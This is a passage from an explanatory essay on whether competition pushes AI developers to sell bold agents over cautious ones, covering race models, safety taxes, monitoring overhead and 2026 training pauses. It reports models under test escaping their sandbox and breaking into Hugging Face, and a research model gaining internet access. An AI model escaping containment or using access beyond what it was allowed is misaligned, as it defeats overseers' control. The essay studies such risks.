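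Both percentages also leave out sessions that the safety system did not flag. If it flagged 1 in 100 auto mode sessions and 1 in 300 manual ones, there would be 24 harmful sessions per 100,000 in auto mode and 21 per 100,000 with manual approval, which would reverse the comparison. The public incidents are even harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many similar jobs went well or how many failures companies kept quiet. An increase in reports in a given year could mean that agents are taking more risks or only that more agents are in use.

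It would be fairer to assign settings at random, or to compare the same users before and after the default changed in August 2026. Users who had already chosen their own settings could serve as a rough comparison group, although they may differ in other ways. Neither design would test claim A, because people give a better model harder work as soon as they have it.

A long record without a disaster says less than it seems to. If each action independently causes a catastrophe with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ actions is

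$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If each action has a probability $p = 3/n$ of causing a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent actions is still about 5%. A million actions without a catastrophe are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a risk of 3 in a million per action. At that rate, a billion actions would cause about 3,000 catastrophes. Real actions also aren't independent, as the power cut showed, and a new model or wider access can suddenly change the risk.

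No incident so far has been a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The recorded failures involve databases, code and blocked streets, and people could repair most of the damage. An agent's record with access to one company's server provides almost no direct evidence about how a far more capable system would behave with far more power.

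## Competition between developers and the price of caution

A developer could know how to build a cautious agent, find that it performs almost as well as a bold one, and still decide not to sell it. Christiano's critic worried about this when he predicted that safe agents might lose to autonomous ones. The argument has four steps:

1. Asking the user costs something, such as a few minutes of waiting on each job.
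2. Buyers or rivals notice the difference.
3. The agent that asks less wins customers.
4. The company that lost them makes its own agent ask less, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose two companies sell an agent that clears disk space, at the same price. The bold agent saves an administrator fifteen minutes per job compared with the cautious one, which is worth $15. But in one job out of 10,000 it destroys something irreplaceable, at a loss of $1 million, and the cautious agent never does. The bold agent's mistakes therefore cost an average of $100 per job, which makes the cautious agent better value by $85. A buyer who runs 100 jobs a year sees the saving every time and has a 99% chance of seeing no disaster that year. Most buyers who judge by their own experience will therefore choose the bold agent, even though it is worse value.

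### Tools and agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a broader version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A *tool AI* only supplies information, and people approve and carry out every action. An *agent AI* acts by itself. Gwern thinks agents will outcompete tools for two reasons.

As AI gets faster, people become the slowest step and a company gains more by removing them, even if the agent that replaces the tool is worse in other ways. People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern writes that in chess contests between teams of people and programs, victories from around 2007 came increasingly from human errors that the opposing program could exploit.

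The other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool, since it can always limit itself to answering questions, and can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

A cautious agent is not a tool in this sense, because it does most of its work alone. Gwern's economic argument applies only to the time it spends waiting, and his point about learning hardly applies, since an agent that checks before deleting a folder can still run its own experiments. His proof even supports letting agents ask, because asking is one more available action. An agent that can ask can match one that can't, and do better when the answer is useful. It still has to learn when to ask, and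 many of the agents in HiL-Bench had not.

Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents to tools "unless they're considerably worse", though he accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption. The spread of Codex and Claude Code supports his general prediction. But Claude Code often stops to ask its users questions, so the success of agents hasn't eliminated asking.

### A race with a safety tax

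The capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer is called a *safety tax*. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, work out how much of this tax developers will pay when each wants to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has these variables:

- $n$ is the number of teams.
- $c$ is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and $\mu$ with equal probability.
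- $s$ is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- $e$ is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its system works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When $\mu$ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by dropping precautions.

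Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all of them choose the same $s$. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than losing, because a win yields $s$ on average and a loss yields $s(1-e)$. But the team would have won with probability $1/n$ anyway, and each of those wins is now riskier by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

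$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is above 1, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to four cases.

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Range of capability $\mu$ | Disaster if teams know nothing | Disaster if teams know their own capability | Disaster if teams know everyone's |
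|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Having more teams, or more enmity between them, usually raises the risk. Risk also rises when capability counts for less, because teams then gain more by skimping on precautions. Surprisingly, it rises too when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team an added reason to take risks.

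When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, $\Delta$. The second team can draw level by choosing safety $s - \Delta$. Winning would then be worth $s - \Delta$ to it, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. These are equal when

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

which is the most safety the leader can afford. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and accepts a 40% chance of disaster. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* similarly suggests that a developer with more capability to spare will spend more on safety, but considers the effect weak in practice.

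The model leaves out customers, courts and any second chance, and it assumes that teams calculate their best strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave in a similar race, using 338 participants in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

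Players took about as many unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. But the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to make players bolder, though this result was less robust. These last two findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. They support the fourth step of the competitive argument, copying, but the players risked only their own payoff and had no customers or staff to answer to.

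### Safety gains spent on speed

Better safety research lets developers give up less performance for safety, but it may not make them safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains why, using the safety-performance tradeoff model by Robert Trager and colleagues. In this model, a developer can get more performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but it also makes a more powerful and riskier system worth building. Competition can then cancel the whole safety gain.

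For example, suppose a company lets its agent make 100 deletions a day without asking, and one in a thousand does serious damage. A better safety check halves that rate. If the company responds by allowing 200 deletions a day, the damage stays the same. But if the agent was already making every deletion the company needed, the company has no reason to allow more, and the damage falls by half. Likewise, in the model, safety research helps most reliably when developers are already so careless that more performance would be prohibitively expensive.

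In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the benefit of better safety research AI developers would lose by speeding up. In the model, three equal labs each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. Gan assumes, as a scenario rather than a forecast, that each lab starts by spending half and that the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tried, the labs lose between 26% and 34% of the improvement this way.

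The labs race because each keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the risk it adds. A racing lab accepts a month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much risk as a rule binding all three labs would require. If one lab slows to the pace of that common rule, its rivals cut research from 50% of their compute to 35%. The total risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. In this scenario, rivals partly follow a cautious lab rather than exploiting its restraint, but one lab's restraint is not an adequate substitute for a rule.

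Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. This is compatible with Armstrong's result that labs take more risks when they know how far behind they are, because sharing the discoveries themselves removes the lead. Gan treats this case as an ideal, since real publication comes with delays and reaches foreign rivals.

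### When caution pays

Caution wins in the disk example if the buyer and seller take enough of the possible loss into account. Let $k$ be the extra cost of the cautious agent per job, $\Delta p$ the amount by which it lowers the chance of disaster, $L$ the loss and $\lambda$ the share of the loss that affects their decisions. The cautious agent is the better choice for them when

$$k < \lambda\,\Delta p\,L$$

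With $k$ at $15 and $\Delta p\,L$ at $100, $\lambda$ has to be above 15%. A court could achieve this by making the seller pay for a fifth of the damage. For the largest catastrophes, $\lambda$ is much smaller, because no company could pay for them and most victims would be neither buyers nor sellers.

Insurance could put a visible price on the same risk if insurers can tell cautious agents from bold ones before losses occur. That is difficult for a new product. After 10,000 jobs without a disaster, the true risk could still be between zero and about 3 in 10,000, so the fair premium in the example could be anywhere from zero to $300 per job. An insurer would probably have to require specific safeguards, such as an approval step before deletions, instead of relying on past results.

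Developers already face some legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework linking its safety practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers how the company handles severe risks, so it is only weak evidence that the law rewards an agent for asking about a folder. The effect of regulation also depends on which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models one company that makes a general AI system and another that adapts it to a particular use. In this model, weak rules aimed only at the second company can reduce safety. Stronger standards for both can leave both better off, because each can then count on the other's commitment.

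Careless developers can also lose customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which two developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but a careless one sells nothing if people discover its carelessness. If carelessness makes a developer twice as fast as a careful rival, its share of sales rises from half to two-thirds. Carelessness then lowers its expected sales if the chance of discovery is above 25%. This calculation leaves out the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first.

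However, in the one clear case of lost business among the deployed systems described earlier, Waymo suspended its San Francisco service after its cars asked more questions than its staff could answer. Customers punish visible failures, which can include unanswered questions.

Some buyers seem to want more control. When Anthropic removed most approval prompts by default, it let its large business customers choose whether to keep them. These customers may value the prompts, or may just dislike having a supplier change their security settings. Either way, a developer that serves such customers has to keep the cautious option available, which slows competition to offer the least cautious product.

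### What developers did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company had found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking abilities, and its policy committed it to pausing in that case.

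OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays". It also reported that monitoring its models, which is part of the safety tax, takes roughly 20% as much inference compute as the work being monitored. A fixed compute budget therefore covers about 17% less work. The 20% overhead is far above the 1% Christiano thought developers could tolerate. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is absorbing this cost instead of charging customers for it.

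Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping and that both were preparing to sell shares to the public. It also suggests that a company can lose staff by being too incautious. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. He expected market pressure to help determine how long such efforts last.

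OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model has to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

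The two pauses together lasted about 25 days. In Gan's model, a delay of that length would lower one of three equal labs' chance of winning the commercial prize from 33.3% to about 32%. The actual drop could be larger, since some work stayed on hold for longer. Still, the estimate suggests that a lab can pause briefly without giving up the race. A year's delay would cut its chance to about 17% in the model, so these pauses are probably weak evidence of whether a lab would accept a delay that long.

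Release decisions also test that willingness. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. It also reports that both companies give some models to selected partners first. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards for the release. OpenAI accepted a delay and extra work but still intended to sell the model. Withholding a finished model altogether would cost more than a two-week pause because the company would give up those sales.

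Six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The voluntary accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company: internal controls that monitor its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, raising the share of compute that every lab uses for safety from 5% to 25% would lower the risk from 75% to about 54%, while combining the same share with a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%.

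OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for outside help with pacing, through collective action among labs and government measures that "shift incentives". A developer would want this if it expected to lose ground by slowing down alone, though rules can also suit a company that can already meet them.

This record shows that developers will make sacrifices for caution in training and release, at least after a serious incident, but not that they will sell agents that consult their users. A pause is one decision by a company's leaders, and customers experience it only as a later release. An agent's questions interrupt customers every day, and they can switch to a rival or turn the questions off. Monitoring is easier to keep than asking because it runs alongside the work and rarely makes anyone wait. A developer could therefore use a fifth of its compute for monitoring and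 still release an agent that seldom consults its user.

### How large a gap the argument needs

The race model gives a threshold for the safety tax. Armstrong and colleagues fix the price of full precautions at one unit of capability. If it is $\tau$ units instead, the leader can afford full safety as long as

$$\tau \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

A leader four months ahead can accept a four-month delay when enmity is 1 and an eight-month delay when it is 0.5. In the second case, the rival could overtake by taking risks, but it would rather let a safe competitor win than risk a disaster. When two rivals are level and know it, even the smallest delay is vulnerable to competition. The size of the gap between cautious and bold systems therefore matters less than how it compares with the gap between developers.

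Caution is less of a disadvantage in the market for ordinary agents than in a race with a single prize, because several products can survive and they differ in price and quality. An overhead of 1% would probably matter little next to those differences. An overhead of a fifth, which is roughly the most that approval prompts seem to have imposed on Claude Code's business users, may be enough for developers to react. In that case, competition favoured a form of caution with less overhead, and Anthropic replaced most of the prompts with a classifier instead of removing the check.

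That option isn't available when only the user can settle the question, such as whether the company still wants last year's records. The developer then has to choose between the delay and the risk. If most of the loss would fall on outsiders, $\lambda$ is close to zero, and the buyer and seller might not accept even a 1% overhead.
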